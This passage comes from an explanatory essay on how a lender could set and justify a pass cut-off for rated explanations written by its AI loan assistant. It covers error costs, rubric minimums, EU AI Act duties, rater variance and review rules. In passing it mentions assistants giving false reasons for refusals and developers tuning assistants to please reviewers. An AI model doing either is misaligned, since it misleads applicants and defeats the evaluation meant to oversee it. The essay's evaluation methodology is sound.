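The lender could truthfully say that 4 comes from an established method and is as good as any other cut-off, but 40 of the 100 letters with false reasons would still pass. The method always produces a best cut-off, even if sound and unsound letters get nearly the same ratings, so the lender should publish both error rates with the cut-off.

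This cut-off is also for single letters. To find one for the average of 50 letters in the same way, the lender would need several assistants it already knew to be acceptable and several it knew to be unacceptable, but it has only one or two on trial.

It could avoid the problem by judging faithfulness without ratings. If it can rerun the model to sort letters for a calibration test, it can also rerun it for a random sample of the assistant's real letters. It could then require, for instance, that 95 per cent of them give a reason that, if changed, would have reversed the refusal. Someone still has to choose the 95 per cent, but managers and applicants can understand the figure and argue about whether it is high enough. Reviewers would then score only clarity and tone.

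### The cost of each mistake

Adding up mistakes treats a wrong pass and a wrong fail as equally bad. But if an unsound letter passes, an applicant might spend a year paying off a debt that had nothing to do with the refusal, whereas if a sound letter fails, an employee rewrites it unnecessarily.

Suppose the lender decides that a wrong pass costs four times as much as a wrong fail, and let p be the chance that a letter is sound. Passing the letter has an expected cost of 4 × (1 − p), and failing it has an expected cost of p. Passing is cheaper when

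4 × (1 − p) < p, which means p > 0.8

In general, the lender should pass a letter only if

p > cost of a wrong pass / (cost of a wrong pass + cost of a wrong fail)

In the calibration test, where half the letters were sound, p was no higher than 0.65 at any score, so no letter from an assistant with that record should pass on its rating alone. If 90 per cent of an assistant's letters are sound, p is 0.77 at a score of 2 and 0.90 at a score of 3, so letters that score 3 or more should pass.

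| Cost of a wrong pass, relative to a wrong fail | Chance of being sound must exceed | Best cut-off if 50% of letters are sound | Best cut-off if 90% are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3 or 4 | 1 or 2 |
| 4 | 80% | No letter passes | 3 |
| 9 | 90% | No letter passes | 3 or 4 |
| 19 | 95% | No letter passes | No letter passes |

The best cut-off ranges from passing everything to passing nothing, even though the reviewers, the rubric and the scores are the same throughout the table. A cut-off that suits one version of the assistant may therefore be wrong for the next, only because the new version makes more or fewer mistakes.

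The reasoning also works backwards, from a cut-off to the relative harm of the two errors. If 90 per cent of letters are sound, a cut-off of 4 is the best choice only if a wrong pass is between 9 and about 16 times as bad as a wrong fail. A lender that uses this cut-off without ever comparing the two errors has still acted as if it accepted a range like this, and it may disagree with the range once it sees it.

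No statistical method can supply the costs. The lender also has a reason to set the ratio too low, because it pays for the rewriting while applicants bear most of the harm from false reasons. It would be better if someone representing applicants helped choose the ratio.

### Cut-offs tied to descriptions

A cut-off is easier to defend if it corresponds to something people can look for. *AI to Learn 2.0* (Shintani, 2026) proposes a rubric for work produced with AI help, such as a student's report or a set of practice exam questions. Raters score the work from 0 to 4 on seven qualities, and it must get at least 3 on four of them: whether people can use it without the original AI model, whether a named person had authority to release it, whether it states its limits, and whether its makers protected sensitive information.

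One of Shintani's examples is a scientific formula with no statement of where it applies. It scores 22 out of 28 but fails, because it gets only 1 for stating its limits and the minimum for that quality is 3. Work at level 3 comes with an explicit statement of where it applies and what to do when it fails, and at level 2 that statement is incomplete. Two raters who disagree can check the work for what is missing, which they could not do with an explainability index of 0.73.

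Shintani nevertheless calls the minimums provisional and says that nobody has validated them. Shintani alone scored the seven examples. One of the four that passed, a system that turns lectures into quizzes, has exactly 3 for stating its limits, so a rater who was one point stricter would have failed it. (Auditability, the quality closest to process traceability, has no minimum, because Shintani thinks the depth of audit that work needs depends on its context.)

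Shintani plans to have independent raters score the examples without knowing which is which, and to report weighted kappa for each quality. Shintani also plans to test whether those raters score obviously weak examples lower than strong ones. If they do, that would be good evidence that the scale puts work in the right order, but not that 3 is the right minimum, because the raters could agree perfectly on the order even if the minimum should be 2 or 4.

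Levels can also describe what a system does. IEEE P7001, a transparency standard from an international engineering association, has separate scales for five groups, including accident investigators and end users. Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, summarise the scale for end users as follows:

| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | General information about how the system works |
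| 2 | The same information in interactive form |
| 3 | Answers to "why did you do that?" |
| 4 | Answers to "what would you do if…?" |
| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs |

A lender that required level 3 could test a system for it in an afternoon by asking some questions, and two testers would probably agree. But the levels concern only whether the system answers, not whether its answers are true. Winikoff and colleagues criticise the standard for this omission, pointing to its own example of an AI system for medical diagnosis. The assessment of that system requires answers to "why?" and "what if?" but no evidence that those answers match the system's reasons.

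Their alternative is a form that uses no numbers. It records whether the reliability of the explanations is low or high, what the developers have done to ensure it, and which questions the system can answer. When they filled it in for ChatGPT as a travel adviser, they found that ChatGPT answered many kinds of question surprisingly well, but they had no information about whether its answers gave the real reasons. Such a system could presumably reach level 3 or 4 of the standard.

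Winikoff and colleagues want assessors to identify the users, their goals and the acceptable risks before they fill in the form, since these determine what counts as adequate. They suggest that a bank could use the form to specify what a loan system must provide. So far, only the three of them have used it, so there is no evidence on whether other assessors would tick the same boxes.

Singapore's testing framework, AI Verify, also does not score its transparency checks. An assessor answers yes, no or not applicable and cites documents as evidence. This makes a pass easy to verify, although a "yes" may show only that a document exists.

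Numerical cut-offs for biometric products have a clearer basis. According to the Swiss research institute Idiap, certification by the FIDO Alliance, an industry body, requires three measured error rates to be below set limits: how often a product rejects the right person, accepts the wrong one, and accepts an attempt to fool it. The alliance still had to choose the limits, but each rate is the frequency of a specific error, such as wrongly rejecting 3 per cent of people. An average rating of 4.0 has no such definite meaning until somebody has compared ratings with independent evidence.

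### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so the Act would matter to the lender if the lender had customers in the EU. Three of its articles deal with records, transparency and explanations, but none of them sets a minimum score.

The European Union's *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024) requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The level of traceability must be "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works after its release. For remote biometric identification, the article also lists the minimum contents of a log, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results. An auditor can check a log against that list item by item, without using ratings.

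Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Deployers must also receive instructions that cover matters such as the system's accuracy and limitations.

The European Union's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most kinds of high-risk system. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

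An average rating is poor evidence that a lender has met this duty, because the right belongs to each person. Even a clear letter would seem to fail if it left out the postcode that decided the refusal, since the postcode is a main element of the decision.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed many of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, and that obligations the amendments don't specifically address keep their original dates.

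| Article | Subject | Date for credit scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Records | 2 December 2027 |
| 13 | Transparency to deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| 86 | Explanations to affected people | Apparently 2 August 2026 |

Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, outside the delayed sections, so it appears to apply already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A lender could therefore argue that the right has no practical effect until December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the requirements on records and transparency start on 2 August 2028.

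A numerical cut-off could still come from technical standards. Under the Act, regulators presume that a high-risk system complies with a requirement if it follows the relevant harmonised standard, a technical specification that the EU has officially recognised. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one such standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

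### Whether an arbitrary cut-off is good enough

The lender could defend its 4.0 without any of these methods. Most cut-offs on a continuous scale are partly arbitrary, but many are useful. People don't suddenly become fit to vote when they turn eighteen, but a voting age works because everyone knows it and officials apply it equally. With a public cut-off of 4.0, developers would likewise know what to aim for, and managers could not lower the standard after an assistant they favoured scored 3.9.

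This is a good defence of the exact position of a cut-off. There is no special reason to set a speed limit at 30 miles per hour instead of 31, but injury data support a limit near 30. In the contrasting-groups example, the evidence favours a cut-off of about 3 or 4, and the lender could reasonably pick either for convenience if it can accept the error rates. If nobody has looked for a range that the evidence supports, a cut-off of 4.0 could be far from any sensible value.

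Ratings are also harder to apply consistently than ages, because two panels may give the same letters different average scores. If a lender applies a cut-off of 4.0 with a lenient panel in spring and a strict one in autumn, letters will have to be better to pass in autumn. The lender could detect this by including some of the spring letters in the autumn batch and checking whether their scores have changed.

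Publishing a cut-off can also weaken it, because a developer can then train an assistant to write letters that reviewers like. A voting age doesn't have this problem, since nobody can change their date of birth. A team that studied the weights in Muhammad and Yow's framework could see that it would pass sooner by improving its logs than by checking whether its explanations were true. Keeping the cut-off secret would reduce this problem but prevent outsiders from checking the rule. A safer course is to publish the cut-off and apply it to something that developers can improve only by making the explanations better, such as the share of letters whose stated reasons still hold when the model is rerun.

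How much justification a cut-off needs depends on what happens to the letters or systems below it. If letters that score under 4 get a second reading, a badly placed cut-off wastes some staff time, and a round number will do. If 4.0 decides whether the lender releases the assistant, or appears on a certificate that its explanations are adequate, applicants and regulators will rely on it as more than a number the lender applies consistently. Without evidence for the cut-off, the certificate could accurately state only that three reviewers gave 50 letters an average of at least 4.0 on a particular rubric.

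## How often other raters would reverse a pass or a fail

The sixth premise is that the lender's average is precise enough to show which side of 4.0 it falls on. To test this, the lender needs to know how much the average would change with other raters, and how often that change would reverse a pass or a fail.

Suppose the letters' true scores have a variance of 0.25 and one rater's error has a variance of 0.75. A single rater's reliability is then 0.25, slightly higher than the best single-rater figures for the Japanese pathology texts.

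### One letter

The standard error of a mean rating is the standard deviation of the averages that different panels would give the same letter. If the raters' errors are independent,

standard error = √(variance of one rater's error / number of raters)

For three raters, the standard error of the panel's average is √(0.75/3), or 0.5. Take a letter with a true score of 4.2, which deserves to pass. It fails if the panel's average is more than 0.2 too low, or 0.4 standard errors. If the averages follow a bell curve, that happens about 34 per cent of the time. With 27 raters, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.90 for the mean, and the standard error falls to 0.17, but the letter still fails about 12 per cent of the time.

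The bell curve allows fractional scores, but reviewers give whole ones. Suppose 43 per cent of reviewers would give this letter a 5, 39 per cent a 4, 13 per cent a 3 and 5 per cent a 2. The average is 4.2 and the spread is nearly the same as before. Three such reviewers often average exactly 4.0, so the letter fails 22 per cent of the time if 4.0 is a pass and 44 per cent of the time if the average has to be above 4.0. With small panels, the lender should decide before anyone scores whether an average equal to the cut-off passes.

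Decision consistency is the chance that a second panel reaches the same verdict as the first. If a letter passes with probability p, two independent panels agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². For the letter at 4.2 and panels of three, this is 0.66² + 0.34², or about 55 per cent, only slightly above the 50 per cent expected if each panel tossed a coin.

Lee and Harris describe a method for a whole batch, which assumes that the two panels' averages follow a joint bell curve with a correlation equal to the reliability of the mean. The last two columns of the table apply this method to a batch of letters whose true scores average 4.0, so half of them deserve to pass.

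| Raters | Reliability of the mean | Standard error | Letter at 4.2 fails | Second panel agrees about that letter | Second panel agrees, whole batch | Verdict matches true score, whole batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 41% | 52% | 58% | 67% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 34% | 55% | 67% | 75% |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 24% | 63% | 77% | 83% |
| 27 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 12% | 80% | 86% | 90% |

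These percentages are for a batch centred on the cut-off, and they would be higher if most letters were far from 4.0. The lender could also avoid the assumptions by giving the same 50 letters to two panels and counting the matching verdicts. Lee and Harris note that most research on classification errors has dealt with errors from test questions, so a direct count is probably safer when the errors come from raters.

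The last column measures accuracy against true scores, not against the facts. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how easily readers could confuse the two. An AI judge marked 180 short answers against ten-point checklists with known correct marks. At pass marks from four to seven points, its verdicts were right 90 to 96 per cent of the time. A dependability index, which testers can calculate without knowing the correct marks, was between 0.52 and 0.74. Even for a perfect marker the index was no higher than 0.68, so it can't be the chance of a correct verdict. The judge also credited 10.4 per cent of the points that were missing and rejected only 0.1 per cent of those that were present. Comparing it with a second, equally lenient judge might not have revealed this leniency.

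For a cut-off, the standard error is more useful than a reliability coefficient because it is in the same units as the scores and doesn't depend on how much the letters differ.

### The whole assistant

The lender's rule applies to the average of 50 letters, and averaging over letters removes some kinds of error but not others. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, separates them. It treats each score as the sum of an overall average, the quality of the letter, the severity of the rater, and a remainder that includes the rater's particular reaction to that letter. If every rater scores every letter,

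variance of the assistant's average = V(letters) / n + V(raters) / k + V(remainder) / (n × k)

where n is the number of letters and k the number of raters. The first term is there because another 50 refusals would produce different letters.

Suppose that severity accounts for 0.2 of the 0.75 error variance and the remainder for 0.55. For three raters and 50 letters, the three terms are 0.005, 0.067 and 0.004, and the standard error is √0.075, or 0.27. Nearly all of it comes from the middle term, which is due to severity. Having the same three raters score more letters doesn't reduce that term, so the standard error stays above √(0.2/3), or 0.26.

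The number of different reviewers therefore matters much more than the number of scores. In the table, the assistant has a true average of 4.2 and should pass.

| Who scores what | Total scores | Standard error | Assistant fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 reviewers, all 50 letters | 150 | 0.27 | 23% |
| 3 reviewers, all 500 letters | 1,500 | 0.26 | 22% |
| 15 reviewers, 10 of the 50 letters each | 150 | 0.15 | 9% |
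| 15 reviewers, all 50 letters | 750 | 0.14 | 7% |
| 150 reviewers, one score each, three per letter | 150 | 0.10 | 2% |

On these figures, the lender's average of 4.1 has a 95 per cent interval of about 3.6 to 4.6. If we know nothing else about the assistant, a new panel of three raters scoring 50 new letters would reverse the pass about 40 per cent of the time.

An analyst who treated the 150 scores as independent would get a standard error of 0.08 and an interval of 3.9 to 4.3. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a similar mistake by resampling real ratings to simulate comparisons between an AI model and a slightly worse copy. One dataset contained social media comments that the same people had rated in batches of 20. When the simulation kept those batches together, the number of ratings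 needed to detect the difference rose from 500 to 2,500 on four of the eight measures. A panel's severity distorts a test against a cut-off more than it distorts these comparisons, because it doesn't cancel out.

The lender could avoid counting severity as error by treating its raters as fixed, in Lee and Harris's terms. The standard error would fall to about 0.09, but the verdict would then describe only what these three reviewers think. That is legitimate if the same three will judge every future version. On a certificate, such a verdict would mislead readers, who will assume that other competent reviewers would have agreed.

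### Using a pilot study to set the numbers

To estimate each variance, the lender runs a generalizability study, or G study, in which a group of reviewers score the same letters. In a decision study, or D study, the lender then puts those estimates into the formula with different numbers of raters and letters.

Suppose ten reviewers each score the same 20 letters. The mean squares, calculated as for the intraclass correlation, are 3.05 for letters, 4.55 for reviewers and 0.55 for the remainder. Then

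V(letters) = (3.05 − 0.55) / 10 = 0.25

V(raters) = (4.55 − 0.55) / 20 = 0.20

and V(remainder) is 0.55. If the lender wants an assistant with a true average of 4.2 to fail no more than 5 per cent of the time, the standard error can be at most 0.2/1.645, or 0.12. With 50 letters and every reviewer scoring all of them, that takes 22 reviewers and 1,100 scores. With 100 letters and three scores per letter, it takes 20 reviewers and only 300 scores.

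The pilot needs many reviewers for the same reason the real assessment does. The lender's three reviewers had averages of 4.4, 4.1 and 3.8, a variance of 0.09. With three reviewers, the 95 per cent interval for that variance runs from about 0.02 to 3.6, which is so wide on a five-point scale that it gives almost no information. With ten, the interval runs from about half the estimate to about three times it.

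Small pilots can produce a variance estimate of zero or less. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) sets negative estimates to zero but identifies them in the results, because they mean the design could not separate the effect from noise. Reviewers A and B, who scored the first ten letters, had an estimated severity variance of zero. A lender that used that zero in the formula would conclude that two reviewers are enough.

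The lender's projection also has to count differences in severity between raters. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) reports a D-study of essay scoring with two tasks and two raters, where the generalizability coefficient was 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for AI raters. Like ICC(3,1), that coefficient leaves out differences in severity. Including them can make the estimated error much larger. For one part of a test of science and mathematics teachers' knowledge, *A Multi-Faceted Approach to Scrutinizing the Reliability of a Measure* (2017) reports a standard error of 0.23 for comparing teachers and 0.35 for judging a teacher's score on its own.

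Researchers give conflicting advice about whether to collect more ratings per item or rate more items. Pandita and colleagues say three to five ratings per item is standard practice and recommend considering more. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) found that spreading a fixed budget over more items did better in all 15 comparisons, significantly in 14. It aimed to predict how panels would label many separate items, which is a different task from telling two models apart. The choice barely affects the precision of the lender's average. If 15 reviewers give 150 scores, the standard error is 0.15 with 50 letters scored three times each and 0.14 with 150 letters scored once. But scoring each letter only once would leave the lender unable to measure agreement.

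A pilot's results also go out of date. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) cites earlier work on writing tests which found that dependability is a property of the design and the population as well as the instrument. A lender should therefore run the pilot again if it hires a different kind of reviewer or starts explaining mortgages.

### Rules for scores near the cut-off

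With an undecided band, only close cases get more ratings. Suppose three raters score each letter. Any letter that averages between 3.5 and 4.5 goes to another 24 raters, and its verdict uses all 27 scores. The letter with a true score of 4.2 fails 16 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent if 27 people score every letter, and it needs about 18 raters on average. A letter with a true score of 3.0 needs only about seven, so most of the ratings saved are on letters that are clearly good or bad.

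The lender should pool the scores rather than count panel verdicts. If nine panels of three each gave a verdict and the majority won, the letter at 4.2 would fail 16 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent if the same 27 scores were averaged. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports a similar result for sorting problems by how often an AI model solved them. A single estimate from 128 attempts was more reproducible than a rule that required four blocks of 32 attempts to agree.

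Essay examiners often use a different rule to decide when another rating is needed. According to Lee and Harris, examiners may average two scores that are equal or adjacent, but send the essay to a more expert rater if the scores are further apart. The expert's score can then replace the others. This rule catches mistakes and unusual readings, but it would send a letter with scores of 1 and 3 for another rating and not one with scores of 4 and 3, although only the second letter is close to the cut-off.

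Under a lower-limit rule, a letter passes only if its average rating minus 1.645 standard errors is at least 4.0. A letter with a true score below 4.0 therefore passes less than 5 per cent of the time. With three raters, the average has to reach 4.82, so all three must give a 5.

The table compares these rules for two letters, one that should pass and one that should fail. Under the rule in the last row, only letters that fail get a second panel. Organisations can adopt this rule without noticing.

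| Rule | Letter at 4.2 wrongly fails | Letter at 3.8 wrongly passes | Average raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 raters | 34% | 34% | 3 |
| 27 raters | 12% | 12% | 27 |
| Undecided band, then 27 raters | 16% | 16% | 18 |
| Lower limit, 3 raters | 89% | 2% | 3 |
| Lower limit, 27 raters | 67% | 0.2% | 27 |
| New panel of 3 for fails only | 12% | 57% | 4 to 5 |

The band reduces both wrong passes and wrong fails, but the lender must collect more ratings. Using the lower limit reduces wrong passes but increases wrong fails, which makes sense if wrong passes do much more harm. Giving fails a second chance has the opposite effect.

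The same rules work for the whole assistant, except that any extra ratings must come from new reviewers. The lender's 4.1 would be undecided under a band of one standard error either side of 4.0, and sending the same three reviewers more letters would hardly help. Under a lower-limit rule, the assistant would need an average of at least 4.45 from three reviewers to pass, and one with a true average of 4.5 would fail 43 per cent of the time. If 15 reviewers split the same 150 scores between them, the required average would drop to 4.24 and such an assistant would fail only 4 per cent of the time. A developer confident in its assistant therefore has a reason to pay for more reviewers.

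### Checking for drift between panels

If raters' severity has a variance of 0.2, a panel of three raters in spring and a different panel of three in autumn would differ in average severity by more than 0.3 points about 41 per cent of the time.

Reference letters, which every panel scores without knowing which they are, can reveal the difference. Suppose the spring panel gave 20 reference letters an average of 3.9 and the autumn panel gives them 3.6. The standard error of this 0.3 gap is √(2 × 0.55/(3 × 20)), or 0.14, so the gap is probably real. With five reference letters the standard error would be 0.27, and the lender couldn't tell whether the gap was real. The letters should cover the whole scale, because a panel may be stricter only about middling letters. If any reviewer serves on both panels, the lender also needs enough letters, or enough time between panels, for that person to forget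 the earlier scores.

If the lender adds 0.3 to the autumn scores, it prevents wrong fails that come only from the autumn panel's strictness. After a lenient panel, it would subtract the difference to prevent wrong passes. But this correction makes the spring panel the standard, so if that panel was too lenient, the corrected scores from every later panel will be too high and will lead to the same kind of wrong passes. A larger group of reviewers should therefore set the reference scores.

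### Whether a known cut-off changes the scores

These calculations assume that raters score a letter the same way whether or not they know the cut-off. A reviewer who knows that 4.0 is a pass, and thinks a letter is good enough to send, may give it a 4 when it matches the anchor for a 3. If this raised the scores of a letter at 3.8 by an average of 0.2, its chance of passing with three raters would rise from 34 to 50 per cent. Agreement might not fall, since all three raters could be inflating their scores. The lender could check for this by telling a random half of its reviewers the cut-off and comparing how often the two halves give 3s and 4s.

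The rules for checking scores can also let knowledge of the consequences influence the scores. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026), former management consultants graded reports by three AI research agents on 70 tasks. One consultant scored each report from 0 to 3 on five criteria. To be accepted, a report had to average at least 2.5, have no zeros, and pass at least 80 per cent of a list of factual checks. A second consultant then reviewed the scores and could change them.

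The instructions give zeros priority in this review because a 0 on any criterion automatically rejects the report. The reviewer should raise a 0 to a 1 if the first consultant's written reasons describe a 1. For example, "multiple factual errors" matches the anchor for a 1 on data integrity, whereas a 0 requires fabricated data. If the reasons describe fabrication or fundamental mathematical errors, the reviewer should confirm the 0. Asthana and colleagues recommend raising the score to keep the report from being rejected for the wrong reason and to reveal mismatches between the rubric and the written reasons.

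Both are sensible, and the reviewer has to follow the anchors, not a feeling that the report deserves to pass. Reviewers also compare every other score with its written reasons, so they can lower a 1 that should have been a 0. But zeros get extra scrutiny because of what they trigger, so the process is more likely to catch a wrong 0 than a wrong 1. Giving only the fails a second panel would create the same imbalance in a stronger form.

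The effect on acceptance is probably tiny. A report with one 0 and four 3s averages 2.4, so it fails the minimum of 2.5 even without the zero rule. Asthana and colleagues found that the rule never rejected a report that would otherwise have been accepted. They keep it as a safeguard for future cases, but with these minimums it can never make a difference. Raising a 0 to a 1 can change the verdict only if the other four scores are all 3.

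The edit matters much more for the benchmark's overall score, which runs from 0 to 100 and drops to 0 if any criterion has a 0. A report that gets one 0 and four 2s and passes 60 per cent of its factual checks scores 0 overall, but it would score 60 if the reviewer raised the 0 to a 1. Without the zero rule, Claude Opus 4.6's average would have been 50.2 instead of 38.5, while that of OpenAI's o3-deep-research would have risen by less than 0.1. The published scores include the reviewers' changes, so they don't show how many zeros the first consultants gave.

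The review also can't show how often another consultant would have reached a different verdict, because the second consultant sees the first one's scores and only checks whether they are defensible. Asthana and colleagues acknowledge this and plan a study in which two consultants grade the same reports in parallel. To reduce the risk of bias when its own scores are checked, the lender could give the checker a random mix of scores from both sides of the cut-off and hide the verdicts.
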